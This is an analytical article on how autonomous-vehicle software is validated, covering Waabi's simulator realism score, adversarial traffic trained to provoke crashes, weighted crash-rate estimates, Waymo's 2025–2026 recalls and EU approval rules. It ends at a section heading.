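Waabi has published a figure for how realistic its simulator is. Urtasun (2025), who founded and runs Waabi, argues in *Simulator realism* that appearance matters less than whether the vehicle drives in simulation as it does on the road. Urtasun also thinks it is not enough to compare overall statistics, such as the number of times a truck brakes hard, because the totals could match even if the simulator gets every individual case wrong. For example, the real truck might brake for pieces of burst tyre that it mistakes for something else, while the simulated one brakes for pedestrians who aren't there.

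Waabi therefore compares individual runs. While a real truck drives on the motorway, it records the sensor data and the state of the driving software. Engineers recreate the situation in the simulator, Waabi World, and start the simulation from one recorded moment. The same version of the software then drives a virtual truck, with simulated camera, radar and lidar data and the time delays of the real onboard computer. The other road users react to what it does. Afterwards, Waabi compares the path of the virtual truck with that of the real one:

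realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Waabi reports a score of 99.7%. According to TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, Waabi has used many thousands of runs, each lasting about 20 seconds because no simulator can recreate real traffic accurately for long.

Urtasun explains the figure with a truck travelling at 30 metres per second. After 30 metres, the simulation predicts positions to within 10 centimetres. In 20 seconds the truck covers 600 metres, and if the error kept growing at the same rate, it would reach 2 metres. An error of 2 metres along the lane hardly matters on an empty road, but it can make the difference between a near miss and a collision. An error of 2 metres sideways would put part of the truck in the next lane. The published formula doesn't distinguish between error along the lane and error sideways.

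The average can also hide serious errors. Suppose the paths differ by 0.2% in 99 of 100 runs and by 10%, or 60 metres, in the remaining run, because the real truck braked hard and the virtual one did not. The average score would still be 99.7%. Uneventful driving also raises the score, since a truck that keeps its lane and speed is easy to predict. Waabi does not publish the spread of the results or separate scores for difficult situations. Its five published examples score between 99.0% and 99.8%, and all are lane changes or merges without an emergency.

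The 99.7% score measures how closely the simulator reproduces the truck's path on the road. If the truck overlooks a pedestrian in the same way on the road and in simulation, the score is still excellent because the two paths match. The score therefore doesn't measure how safe the truck is, or what share of crashes the simulator predicts correctly.

A match between real and simulated runs applies only to the situations and software version tested. Urtasun claimed more in an interview with Tech Brew (2025), saying that a company whose runs match across very many situations that reflect reality has basically proven that there is no difference between simulation and the real world. Paired runs are possible only for situations that a truck has really driven through, which include few emergencies and no encounters with elephants. Waabi could stage some emergencies on a test track, as Waymo does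 with soft dummies, but the situations that most need simulation will always have the fewest pairs. A retrained version of the software might also react to details that the old one ignored, such as reflections on a wet road, and the simulator might reproduce those badly. Waabi would therefore have to repeat at least some of the paired runs after retraining.

No outside group appears to have repeated the test. In the article TTNews carried, Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at the driving-software developer Wayve, calls a 99.7% match in trajectory a strong result but says its significance is unclear without technical details. An independent test would require access to Waabi's simulator, software and recordings. Urtasun has called on other companies to publish their own scores, but these would be comparable only if everyone used the same kinds of situation and the same definition of distance.

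### Traffic that learns to cause crashes

Waabi also lists automatically creating stress tests among its simulator's main functions. Such tests are hard to create because good driving software rarely fails, so it handles almost every random variation of a scenario successfully.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) at the University of Michigan trained simulated traffic to cause crashes. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from rewards. This normally fails for crashes because the program tries millions of actions that make no difference and hardly ever receives a reward. The researchers therefore removed from the training data every moment that was unlikely to lead to a crash. In one experiment, this left 0.7% of the data, from which the program learned to cause more crashes.

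During the tests, the surrounding cars behave like recorded human drivers most of the time. One of them makes a dangerous move, such as a tight cut-in, only at selected moments and with a probability the program has learned. In one situation the program produced, a car cut in and made the test car brake, which let another car change lanes 2.8 seconds later and cause a collision.

The table shows how many tests Feng and colleagues needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%. The figures for ordinary traffic on the test tracks are calculations, since nobody could run that many tests with a real car.

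| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, in simulation | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| German roundabout, in simulation | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Motorway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| City test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the tracks, a real car drove on real roads while a computer added virtual traffic to what the car perceived. The car ran Autoware, an open-source driving program used mostly in research.

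*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) turned the method into a simulation platform and found a crash that a fixed list of tests could easily omit. A car cut in aggressively, and the Autoware car braked to a complete stop. The other car drove away, but the Autoware car set off again so cautiously that the driver behind failed to react in time and hit it. Both dangerous moves were on the researchers' own list, but nobody had written a test that combined them this way.

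It was unclear whether such searches would work on commercial software, which fails much less often. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried two of them on the planning software of the truck developer Torc, which helped fund the work. In the test, a car cuts in ahead of the truck. The researchers imitated sensor errors by changing the car's position in the data the software received, while leaving the traffic itself unchanged. At a distance of 18 metres, a typical error along the road was 1.4 metres.

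They first drew the errors at random, and the truck never crashed in 2,000 runs. That alone doesn't prove much, since a truck that crashed on average once in 670 runs would still have a 5% chance of completing all 2,000 without one. The first search method used reinforcement learning to find errors that cause a crash. It produced collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, but these were nearly all alike and required far less likely errors than the second method's. The second method repeatedly kept the 30% of error patterns that brought the truck closest to the other car and trained a generator on them. It produced collisions in only nine of 300 runs, but they were more varied, and the errors were about as likely as those drawn at random.

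Warner and colleagues judged that the truck could not have braked hard enough to prevent four of the nine collisions, and blamed the planning software for the other five. Engineers want a search to find collisions like those five, because they can then start correcting the software. The researchers assumed a distribution of sensor errors instead of measuring one, so the study does not show whether real sensors ever produce such errors. They also did not compare the results with a real truck.

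Companies can also train driving programs on the situations a search finds. *RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of real crashes to select dangerous but realistic behaviour for the simulated traffic. Driving programs trained against this traffic succeeded 9.2% more often on average across seven test settings. Engineers still need to test the trained programs on situations held out from training.

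### From generated crashes to a crash rate

A search makes crashes much more frequent than they are on the road, so the raw numbers say nothing about real risk. Testers can correct for this if they know how much more frequent each situation has become. They give every crash a weight, its real frequency p(x) divided by its generated frequency q(x), and average over all n tests:

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ p(x) / q(x)

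The sum includes only the tests that end in a crash. Suppose a program generates 10,000 cut-ins and the car collides in 20 of them. All 20 are of kinds that the program generates 1,000 times more often than they occur among real cut-ins. Each collision then counts as one thousandth of a collision, and the estimated rate is

20 × 0.001 / 10,000 = 0.000002

or two collisions per million real cut-ins. With seven cut-ins an hour, as in the drone recordings of German motorways, that would be one collision every 71,000 hours or so. To see 20 collisions without the search, testers would have to simulate about ten million ordinary cut-ins.

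Feng and colleagues checked this method against ordinary simulation. In the trained traffic, the car crashed in about one test in 300, compared with one in 6.3 million in ordinary traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed within the precision of the estimates. The rates for different types of crash agreed only roughly, because the 234 million ordinary tests produced about 37 crashes.

The estimate can depend heavily on a single collision. If 19 of the 20 collisions each have a weight of one thousandth, but the program generates the last kind only twice as often as it occurs on real roads, the last collision has a weight of one half. The estimate then rises from 2 to 52 per million, almost entirely because of that one test. Testers need many more runs before they can rely on such a result.

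The method also works only if the program can generate every situation in which the car could crash. A kind of crash that it never generates adds nothing to the total, just as a missing scenario type adds nothing to TNO's estimate of risk. Feng and colleagues varied only the road and the movements of vehicles. They left out weather, roadworks and most of the other layers that PEGASUS distinguishes, so their rates don't cover driving in rain, for example.

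Testers also need to know how often each situation really occurs. If dangerous cut-ins are ten times as common as they assume, the true rate of crashes from those cut-ins is ten times their estimate. For an elephant on a motorway, there is no known frequency. The share of elephants in Genie's training videos is no substitute, because people are more likely to film an elephant than an empty road. A generated elephant is a useful test of whether the car stops, but at best it gives an upper limit on the crash rate. If elephants turn up less than once in a billion kilometres, they cause less than one crash in a billion kilometres, even if the car hits every one.

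Sun and colleagues used weighted results from about 6,000 test runs to estimate that Autoware crashes 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, or once every 240 miles. That is about 2,000 times the human rate they cite. They gave the software the true positions of all road users, so the estimate leaves out perception errors. Without a comparison with real driving, it is hard to tell how much of the rate is due to Autoware and how much to the simulated traffic.

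At the carmaker that Song and colleagues studied, practitioners already use a related method called subset simulation, which breaks a rare event into steps. Suppose a car comes within 10 metres of another in a tenth of runs, within 5 metres in a tenth of those, within 1 metre in a tenth of those, and collides in a tenth of those. The collision rate is then one in 10,000. Testers can estimate the probability of each step from a modest number of runs. The practitioners said such methods work poorly when a scenario has many variables, as most city scenarios do.

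After retraining, testers must run new tests to estimate the new version's crash rate, but they may be able to reuse the trained traffic. Feng and colleagues used theirs, unchanged, to test a second driving model and still got an accurate estimate about 1,000 times faster than with ordinary traffic. If the new version has very different weaknesses, the trained traffic may rarely expose them, and testers will need more runs for the same precision.

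### Can a model generate what nobody has thought of?

Waymo says that Genie's general knowledge lets it explore situations its fleet has never directly observed. A reader in the online discussion *The Waymo World Model* objected that engineers still don't know which rare situations they need to simulate. The elephant example supports both points. Waymo's logs may well contain no elephants, so the model does add something. But an engineer who asks for an elephant has already thought of it, so it is a known situation under ISO 21448. The prompt makes it possible to test a known situation that nobody could test before.

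A model can probably only recombine what it has learned, in some sense, but recombination can still produce rare and dangerous situations. The fatal Tesla crash described earlier came from a rare combination of four ordinary conditions. An engineer might ask only for "a truck crossing the road in the morning" and let the model vary the rest. If the right colour, height and angle each came up in one scene in ten, and the right sky in one in twenty, all four would coincide in about one scene in 20,000. A company with enough computers can generate that many, and a program can pick out the ones in which the car fails. The rear-end collision that Sun and colleagues found also came from combining familiar elements.

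Recombination is less likely to help with things that behave unlike anything in the training data, such as a new type of vehicle. It is also hard to judge whether an invented scene is correct in details that matter to the car. Checking the generated lidar data for an elephant, for example, would require scanning a real one with a car's lidar. Engineers who investigate a failure in such a scene may find that the simulator was at fault, but they have little reason to look closely when the car passes, so they can easily miss a mistake in the simulator.

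Engineers can base some prompts on real crashes. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) describes a method that uses a language model to turn written accounts of automated-vehicle crashes, taken from the US road safety authority's records, into simulator tests. This adds failures that engineers at one company may never have considered, including some that only automated cars cause, but only after a crash has happened.

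In the earlier review of 419 conflicts from road testing, 106 were missing from Waymo's library. Waymo could test its claim by freezing a large collection of generated scenes, waiting for the next few hundred conflicts on the road, and counting how many the collection already contained. Waymo's announcement includes no such count, but if the collection contained most of the conflicts missing from the ordinary library, that would be good evidence that general video knowledge helps generate unknown situations.

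## Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026: what the road showed after release

Waymo weighs twelve criteria before it releases new software, but its cars have still made mistakes on the road that the company had to correct. An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect must recall the affected vehicles and describe the defect to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo owns its cars and updates their software remotely, so it has sometimes completed the repair before filing the recall.

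| Recall filed | What the cars did | Vehicles | Events reported | Remedy | Did it happen again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hit chains and gates | 1,212 | 16 collisions | New software | No later cases in the filing |
| December 2025 | Drove past stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations | New software | Yes |
| May 2026 | Drove into floodwater on a faster road | 3,791 | 1 | Narrower operating domain, software to follow | Yes |
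| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 | New software and operational changes | Yes |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 | No freeway driving, software to follow | Too early to tell |
| November 2026 | Moved off after an officer had stopped it | 4,488 | 1 collision | New software | Too early to tell |

The first four vehicle counts come from Waymo's reports to NHTSA. The figure of 4,488 comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The cars share their software, so each recall covers most or all of the driverless fleet, even if few cars went wrong.

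Testing could have missed such a fault in three ways. Waymo may never have tested that type of situation, or may have tested it in too few combinations of circumstances. It may also have tested the right situation but used the wrong pass mark, accepting behaviour that it should have rejected. Waymo's reports to NHTSA don't describe the tests before release, so they can only suggest which of these happened.

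Most of these situations would not belong in Waymo's collision-avoidance library, because no other road user does anything dangerous in them. They are also more common than the hazards in Koopman's heavy-tail argument, since learner drivers are taught about school buses, floods and roadworks.

Waymo's collisions with chains and gates show how long a known problem can last. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and cited seven collisions since December 2022. Waymo replied that it had already identified the problem and was working on it. It later reported nine more collisions, the last in December 2024, while the corrected software was still reaching the fleet. Nobody was hurt. Waymo blamed both how the software detected these barriers and how it responded to them, but did not say whether its tests had included no chains or too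 few kinds.

### A school bus fault that came with an update

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights flash and its stop arm, a hinged stop sign, is out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars stopped or slowed, then drove on while the arm was still out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced this to a feature that keeps its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles.

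The feature already existed, but a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the bus's way, and drove the car on to clear the road.

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. In October, engineers noticed that such cases were becoming more frequent and found the cause. NHTSA had meanwhile opened an investigation after a media report of a single incident, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November, finishing 56 days after the first known case. In that time its cars received 12 citations, but none of the cases led to a collision.

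Waymo had clearly considered school buses, since its cars stopped for them and the earlier software had not shown this fault. In ISO 21448's terms, an update had made a known safe situation unsafe. A regression test in which the bus stood still for long enough should have revealed the fault. Waymo may have had no such test, may have ended it once the car stopped, or may have counted it as passed if the car drove on without hitting anyone. The public documents do not show which of these happened.

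Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. It still chose a recall, so it did not treat human violations as an excuse for the fault. But if Waymo used the human rate as its pass mark for this behaviour before release, it could have accepted many violations, because people pass stopped buses too.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal crash investigators, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the correction. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from an office, whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

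The car's movements looked much like those in the recall, but the failure was different. The car had stopped correctly, then moved off because of a human mistake. Tests of the driving software alone would miss that, so a library for such a service also needs scenarios in which the remote assistant gives a wrong answer.

Waymo had tried to check its correction with real buses. School Transportation News reports that in early December the Austin school district provided seven buses and a car park, where Waymo tested two cars for four hours. Two or three more violations followed. If the cars had stopped correctly 100 times that day, this would have shown only, with 95% confidence, that they fail in fewer than 3% of such encounters. If the fleet met 1,000 stopped buses each school day, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would still mean an average of one violation a day.

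Pickford, speaking for the school district in The Texas Tribune (2026), complained that "the Waymos were not learning", whereas people who get a ticket tend not to reoffend. A Waymo car that gets a ticket drives the same way until engineers find the cause of the violation and release a correction.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it identified came after the remedy was complete, but opening an inquiry is not a finding that the remedy failed. Austin's schools documented 19 violations and Atlanta's six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA keeps its own total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

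Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That suggests an improvement, but schools close for the summer, and a citation requires a camera or a witness. The first known case, in September 2025, led to no citation.

### Floodwater and the edge of the operating domain

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed but kept going. The water swept it into a creek, according to Claims Journal (2026). Waymo described the general fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) as slowing but not stopping for such water on higher-speed roads.

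So Waymo had prepared its software at least well enough to recognise a flood. The reference to higher-speed roads suggests that the tests lacked a combination of conditions, perhaps because Waymo had tested floods mainly on slow streets. The pass mark could explain the problem equally well, because a test might have counted slowing down as a sensible response. Stopping on a fast road is also risky, since a driver behind may not react in time, and most standing water is shallow enough to drive through. Waymo's report does not show how the company had weighed these dangers.

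Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the operating domain. It used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall.

A restriction like this works only if someone knows in time that the road ahead is outside the domain. On 20 May, more than two inches (5 cm) of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. The Next Web reports that streets flooded before the National Weather Service issued a warning, so Waymo lacked one of the signals it relies on. One empty car got stuck and had to be recovered, and Waymo said "a handful" of others were delayed. A passenger told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that her taxi got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety into a flooded church car park. Waymo suspended service in Atlanta for a week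 and paused it in other cities.

The newspaper asked how a car would respond if a burst water main flooded the road, and Waymo didn't answer. Weather restrictions can't keep a car from encountering such a flood, so the car would have to recognise the danger and stop. Nobody outside Waymo can calculate how often the software fails to do this, because the company has not published how many flooded roads its cars handled correctly.

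### Closed freeway lanes, three times in one year

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 13 events on three dates. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on a recall in June.

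The events cluster because the cars run the same software. If one car misreads a row of cones, the next will probably misread it too, until someone closes the route or the scene changes. When a human driver makes a mistake, the next driver usually does not repeat it. The 13 events may therefore count as only a few independent discoveries in an estimate of what a library lacks.

Waymo said that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given priority to avoiding another freeway hazard, or both. A failure of recognition suggests that the library had too few arrangements of signs, cones and barriers. Wrong priorities would suggest that the tests checked too few aspects of the car's behaviour. For example, if a slow lorry blocked the open lane and the car drove around it through a gap in the cones, a test that measured only the distance to the lorry would record a pass.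 It seems unlikely that Waymo had no construction zones in its tests, but again its report does not rule this out.

Waymo's remedy included new software that was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car down if it might be inside one. Waymo also made operational changes, improving its handling of planned closures and giving its remote assistants more ways to help. It returned to the freeways from 25 June.

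The problem recurred a little over three months later. Rivers reports eight events in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It noted that the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide and filed another recall. It is still working on the software remedy for that recall.

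Whether the November event showed the same fault as the spring ones depends on how narrowly situation types are defined. The cars missed ramp signs in April, drove between cones in May and met a moving police roadblock in November. If these all belong to one broad type, "closed freeway lane", the remedy failed, but if the types are narrower, Waymo may have corrected each problem and then run into the next. A regression set made from the 13 spring events could not have shown whether Waymo had fixed the general problem or only those particular scenes. Testing for a general fix would have required closures held out from training, in layouts the engineers had not yet seen.

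### Driving on after a correct stop

The other recall of November 2026 concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. On 8 May, a Waymo car stopped at a junction when an officer signalled it to. Other vehicles then briefly hid the officer, and the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. These details come from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a weak source, but The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms the collision and that the officer was hidden. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November.

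The missing combination is probably a sequence in which an officer gives a signal and then disappears from view while the signal still applies. A library with thousands of clips of officers could lack this sequence if each clip ended when the car had obeyed.

The worst known failure of this kind involved Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate and published the firm's technical review in January 2024. According to Exponent, the robotaxi braked but struck the woman and ran over her, then stopped.

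Up to this point, a human driver might well have done no better. But the software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and it was programmed to respond to those by pulling over instead of staying where it was. The car drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h), dragging the woman underneath. A camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop, but the software neither identified nor tracked her.

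Each event in this sequence is harder to find in a scenario library than the one before it. Crash records contain many pedestrians hit by cars, some thrown into another lane, and a few struck by a second vehicle. Hardly any would show the second vehicle stopping and then pulling over with the person beneath it, because a human driver would normally get out to look. This risk comes from automation and begins after the collision.

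A collision-avoidance test could include the whole approach and still miss this failure, because its result is decided at first contact. Estimating injury from the speed of impact also leaves out whatever the car does next. A separate test of pulling over could have passed too, since pulling over is a sensible response to many minor crashes. Testers need scenarios that continue after the impact, with a person under or beside the car and incomplete sensor data. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that the car would stay still after a crash like this one.

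### The crash rate beside the recalls

Waymo's injury crash rate remains much lower than that of human drivers, at 0.67 per million driverless miles against an estimated 3.77. Rivers repeats the company's claim of a 95% reduction in serious crashes. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo's safety chief also cited 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians (a reduction of about 92%) when the company announced the school bus recall.

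Waymo's side of the comparison uses the crashes it must report to NHTSA, whoever was at fault. For the human side, Waymo divides the crashes in police records from the same areas by the estimated miles people drove there, and adjusts for where in each city its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure to allow for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police.

The correction for unreported crashes accounts for only part of the gap. NHTSA has estimated that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without a correction of that size, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is an easier standard than the attentive driver in Waymo's release tests. Waymo began its public freeway service only in 2025, so the miles probably come mostly from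 ordinary streets and provide less evidence about freeways.

The Los Angeles Times' own analysis of federal data, cited in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), also shows Waymo's crash rate per million miles falling. The number of crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles still tripled in a year because the company put more cars on the road.

The crash rate is a poor way to find faults like those in the recalls, because hardly any of the events led to an injury. Even if all 13 of the spring's construction zone events had ended in injury crashes, Waymo's overall rate would have risen only from 0.67 to about 0.72 per million miles, and its advantage would have fallen from 82% to 81%. The rate of serious crashes, which are much rarer, could have risen proportionally far more. The average also covers years of software versions, while the software with the school bus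 fault was in general use for about two months.

The absence of collisions also does not show that the faults were harmless. Waymo reported none in the 24 events of the two freeway recalls. Even if those events had been independent, the collision risk could have been as high as about 12% per event, at 95% confidence, which is much too high for a crew working behind the cones. They were not independent, since up to seven cars made the same mistake on one day, so the true risk could be higher still.

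## Safety standards and vehicle law: how much coverage is enough

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in the autumn despite its June recall. No scenario library is ever complete, so standards bodies and lawmakers have to decide how much risk a company may leave and what evidence it must provide. A required coverage percentage would be easy to check but would be a poor measure of that risk.

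### From coverage to risk

Let pᵢ be the share of situations on the road that belong to type i in the library, and fᵢ the probability that the car fails in one of them. Let m be the missing mass and f_u the probability that the car fails in a situation of a type the library lacks. The probability that the car fails in the next situation is then

residual risk = Σ pᵢ fᵢ + m × f_u

Suppose the scenario types in the library cover 99.9% of situations, and the car fails in one in 10 million of these. In the other 0.1%, it fails in one in 1,000. The unseen 0.1% then accounts for about 91% of the risk, as the first row of the table shows.

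| Failures per billion situations | Known types | Unseen types | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Failure rate in known types cut to a tenth | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| Missing mass halved | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Failure rate in unseen types halved | 100 | 500 | 600 |

Making the car ten times better at everything in the library reduces the risk by only 8%. Halving the missing mass, or teaching the car to be more careful when it doesn't recognise something, reduces the risk by 45%. The formula doesn't include coverage. Testing every type on the list helps engineers estimate the failure rates fᵢ, but not m or f_u.

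To turn an estimate of failures into an estimate of harm, analysts multiply each term by the severity of the outcome. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) gives such a sum for critical scenarios like a burst tyre. Like TNO's estimate, this sum leaves out unknown scenarios, which account for most of the risk in the example.

The failure rate in unseen situations, f_u, is the hardest quantity to estimate. Engineers can estimate it by recording whether the car fails the first time it encounters each new type of situation, before anyone corrects the software. If it gets through 200 first encounters without failing, they can say with 95% confidence that f_u is below 1.5%. With a missing mass of 0.1%, that still allows up to 15,000 failures per billion situations. Showing with the same confidence that f_u is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000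 first encounters without a failure.

### A stopping rule that follows the accepted risk

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, object to using coverage as a reason to stop testing. Even at 100% coverage, they write, the probability of a crash in a random scenario or mile remains unknown. They argue that the decision to stop should depend on how much residual risk assessors will accept.

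Their basic measure is the probability of failure per scenario, with scenarios drawn as often as they occur in the operating domain. They calculate it like the first part of the formula above, so it gives the whole risk only if the logical scenarios together cover the entire domain. If assessors accept one failure in 10,000 random scenarios, testers could stop after about 30,000 without a failure.

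Zhao and colleagues also question whether searching for difficult scenarios always makes a car safer. They cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing such faults hardly improves reliability. A search for extreme scenarios could find many such faults, while ordinary driving reveals fewer but more important ones.

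They compare the two approaches with a simple model, illustrated here with example numbers. Suppose a library has 100 scenario types and there is time for 10,000 tests. The testers can either run 100 tests of each type or draw scenarios at random, as often as they occur in traffic. The software has one fault, which makes the car fail in 1% of situations of a single type.

| Share of traffic that the faulty type makes up | Chance of missing the fault with 100 tests per type | Chance of missing it with random scenarios |
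|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 90% |
| 1% | 37% | 37% |
| 10% | 37% | Less than 0.01% |

Equal testing does better when the faulty type is rarer than one in 100, and random testing does better when it is more common. The model assumes that engineers remove the fault completely once they find it and create no new one, but retraining a neural network doesn't guarantee either.

Zhao and colleagues propose comparing failure rates in simulation with those on the road, whereas Waabi's realism score compares paths. In an example invented by Zhao's team, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The testers want 95% confidence that the two rates differ by no more than two percentage points. They get only 83% confidence, so they improve the simulator until it passes. They then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and conclude, with 90% confidence, that the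 true rate on the road is between 0.7% and 5.0%.

That result is disappointing, because the 500 road scenarios alone give a range of 2.1% to 4.7% at the same confidence. The simulation adds nothing until the testers can show a much closer match, which takes more road data. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that two failure rates can be equal even when the failures are quite different. They call their models a proof of concept and leave open what failure rate society should accept.

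### One death in 10 million hours

ISO 21448, whose four areas of known and unknown situations appeared at the beginning, leaves the accepted risk to the manufacturer. The manufacturer sets an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of a certain kind of harm, and derives validation targets from it, such as a number of hours to drive without that harm. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reproduces the standard's formula for a test without any such event:

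hours = −ln(α) / A

Here A is the accepted rate per hour and α is the chance of passing a car that is only just at that rate.

The European Union has published a possible value for A. A footnote in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in 10 million hours. The figure isn't binding, and manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that these also rule out unreasonable risk. With α = 0.05, testing it directly would take

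−ln(0.05) / 0.0000001 ≈ 30 million hours

without a death. At 25 miles per hour, that is about 750 million miles, nearly three times the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Waymo's fleet would need almost four years at its present pace, on a single version of the software.

Cars that are safer than required would also often fail this test. A car twice as safe as required has only a 22% chance of completing 30 million hours without a death, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. The calculation also assumes that the test routes adequately cover known and unknown hazards.

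Scenario tests can check parts of the target. Suppose a manufacturer assigns a tenth of the accepted risk to cut-ins, the car encounters seven cut-ins an hour, and one cut-in crash in 100 is fatal. The car can then crash in at most one of every 7 million cut-ins. Testers could support that rate with about 21 million random simulated cut-ins without a crash, or far fewer if they search for dangerous cut-ins and weight the results.

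No such test is possible for unseen situations, but the target limits how often the car may meet them. A car meets 450 eight-second situations an hour. If one unseen situation in 100,000 ended in a death, the missing mass could be at most one in 45,000, even if the known situations carried no risk. The car could then meet an unseen situation no more than once every 100 hours on average. If a tenth as many of these situations ended in a death, the car could meet them ten times as often. A required level of completeness therefore makes sense only together with a figure for how safely the car handles unseen situations.

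### The European minimum scenarios

The EU regulation applies to vehicles that carry people or goods in a defined area or on a fixed route, and to automated parking. Besides the indicative figure, it contains a list of minimum scenarios with exact values. For a cut-in, its table of limits follows from

minimum time to collision = 0.1 + 0.3 / 2 + v / (2 × 6) seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The rule allows the car 0.1 seconds to start braking and 0.3 seconds to reach its full deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. If the time to collision at the moment of the cut-in is longer than this minimum, the car must avoid the crash, provided the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

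In the recorded cut-in described at the beginning, the car had 4.3 seconds before a collision, so the rule is easy to meet. The harder variant, with a gap of 8 metres and a speed difference of 30 km/h, leaves 0.96 seconds. This is just above the limit of 0.94 seconds, so the car has to avoid this crash too, although an attentive driver who needs 0.8 seconds to react could not avoid it. For a shuttle with standing passengers, the limit is based on gentler braking and rises to 1.9 seconds, or a gap of about 16 metres at the same speed difference.

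Manufacturers must add their own scenarios for reasonably foreseeable critical situations and document how they generated them. The values in these scenarios should not be limited to those already observed in databases, which is sensible because the recordings contain few extreme cut-ins. If the vehicle depends on remote staff, the scenarios must include failures by those staff, such as the wrong answer that sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin. The regulation lists roadworks and police officers among the things the car may have to recognise.

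The approval authority assesses the manufacturer's safety argument through spot checks and tests. If the evidence satisfies the authority, the residual risk is legally acceptable for entry into service, but the manufacturer remains responsible for safety afterwards. The 2022 text defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The current wording may differ, because an amendment in force since 24 March 2026 adapted several definitions, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law. *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that the amendment's main effect was to lift the limit on vehicle numbers for automated valet parking.

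### Foreseeable, preventable and documented

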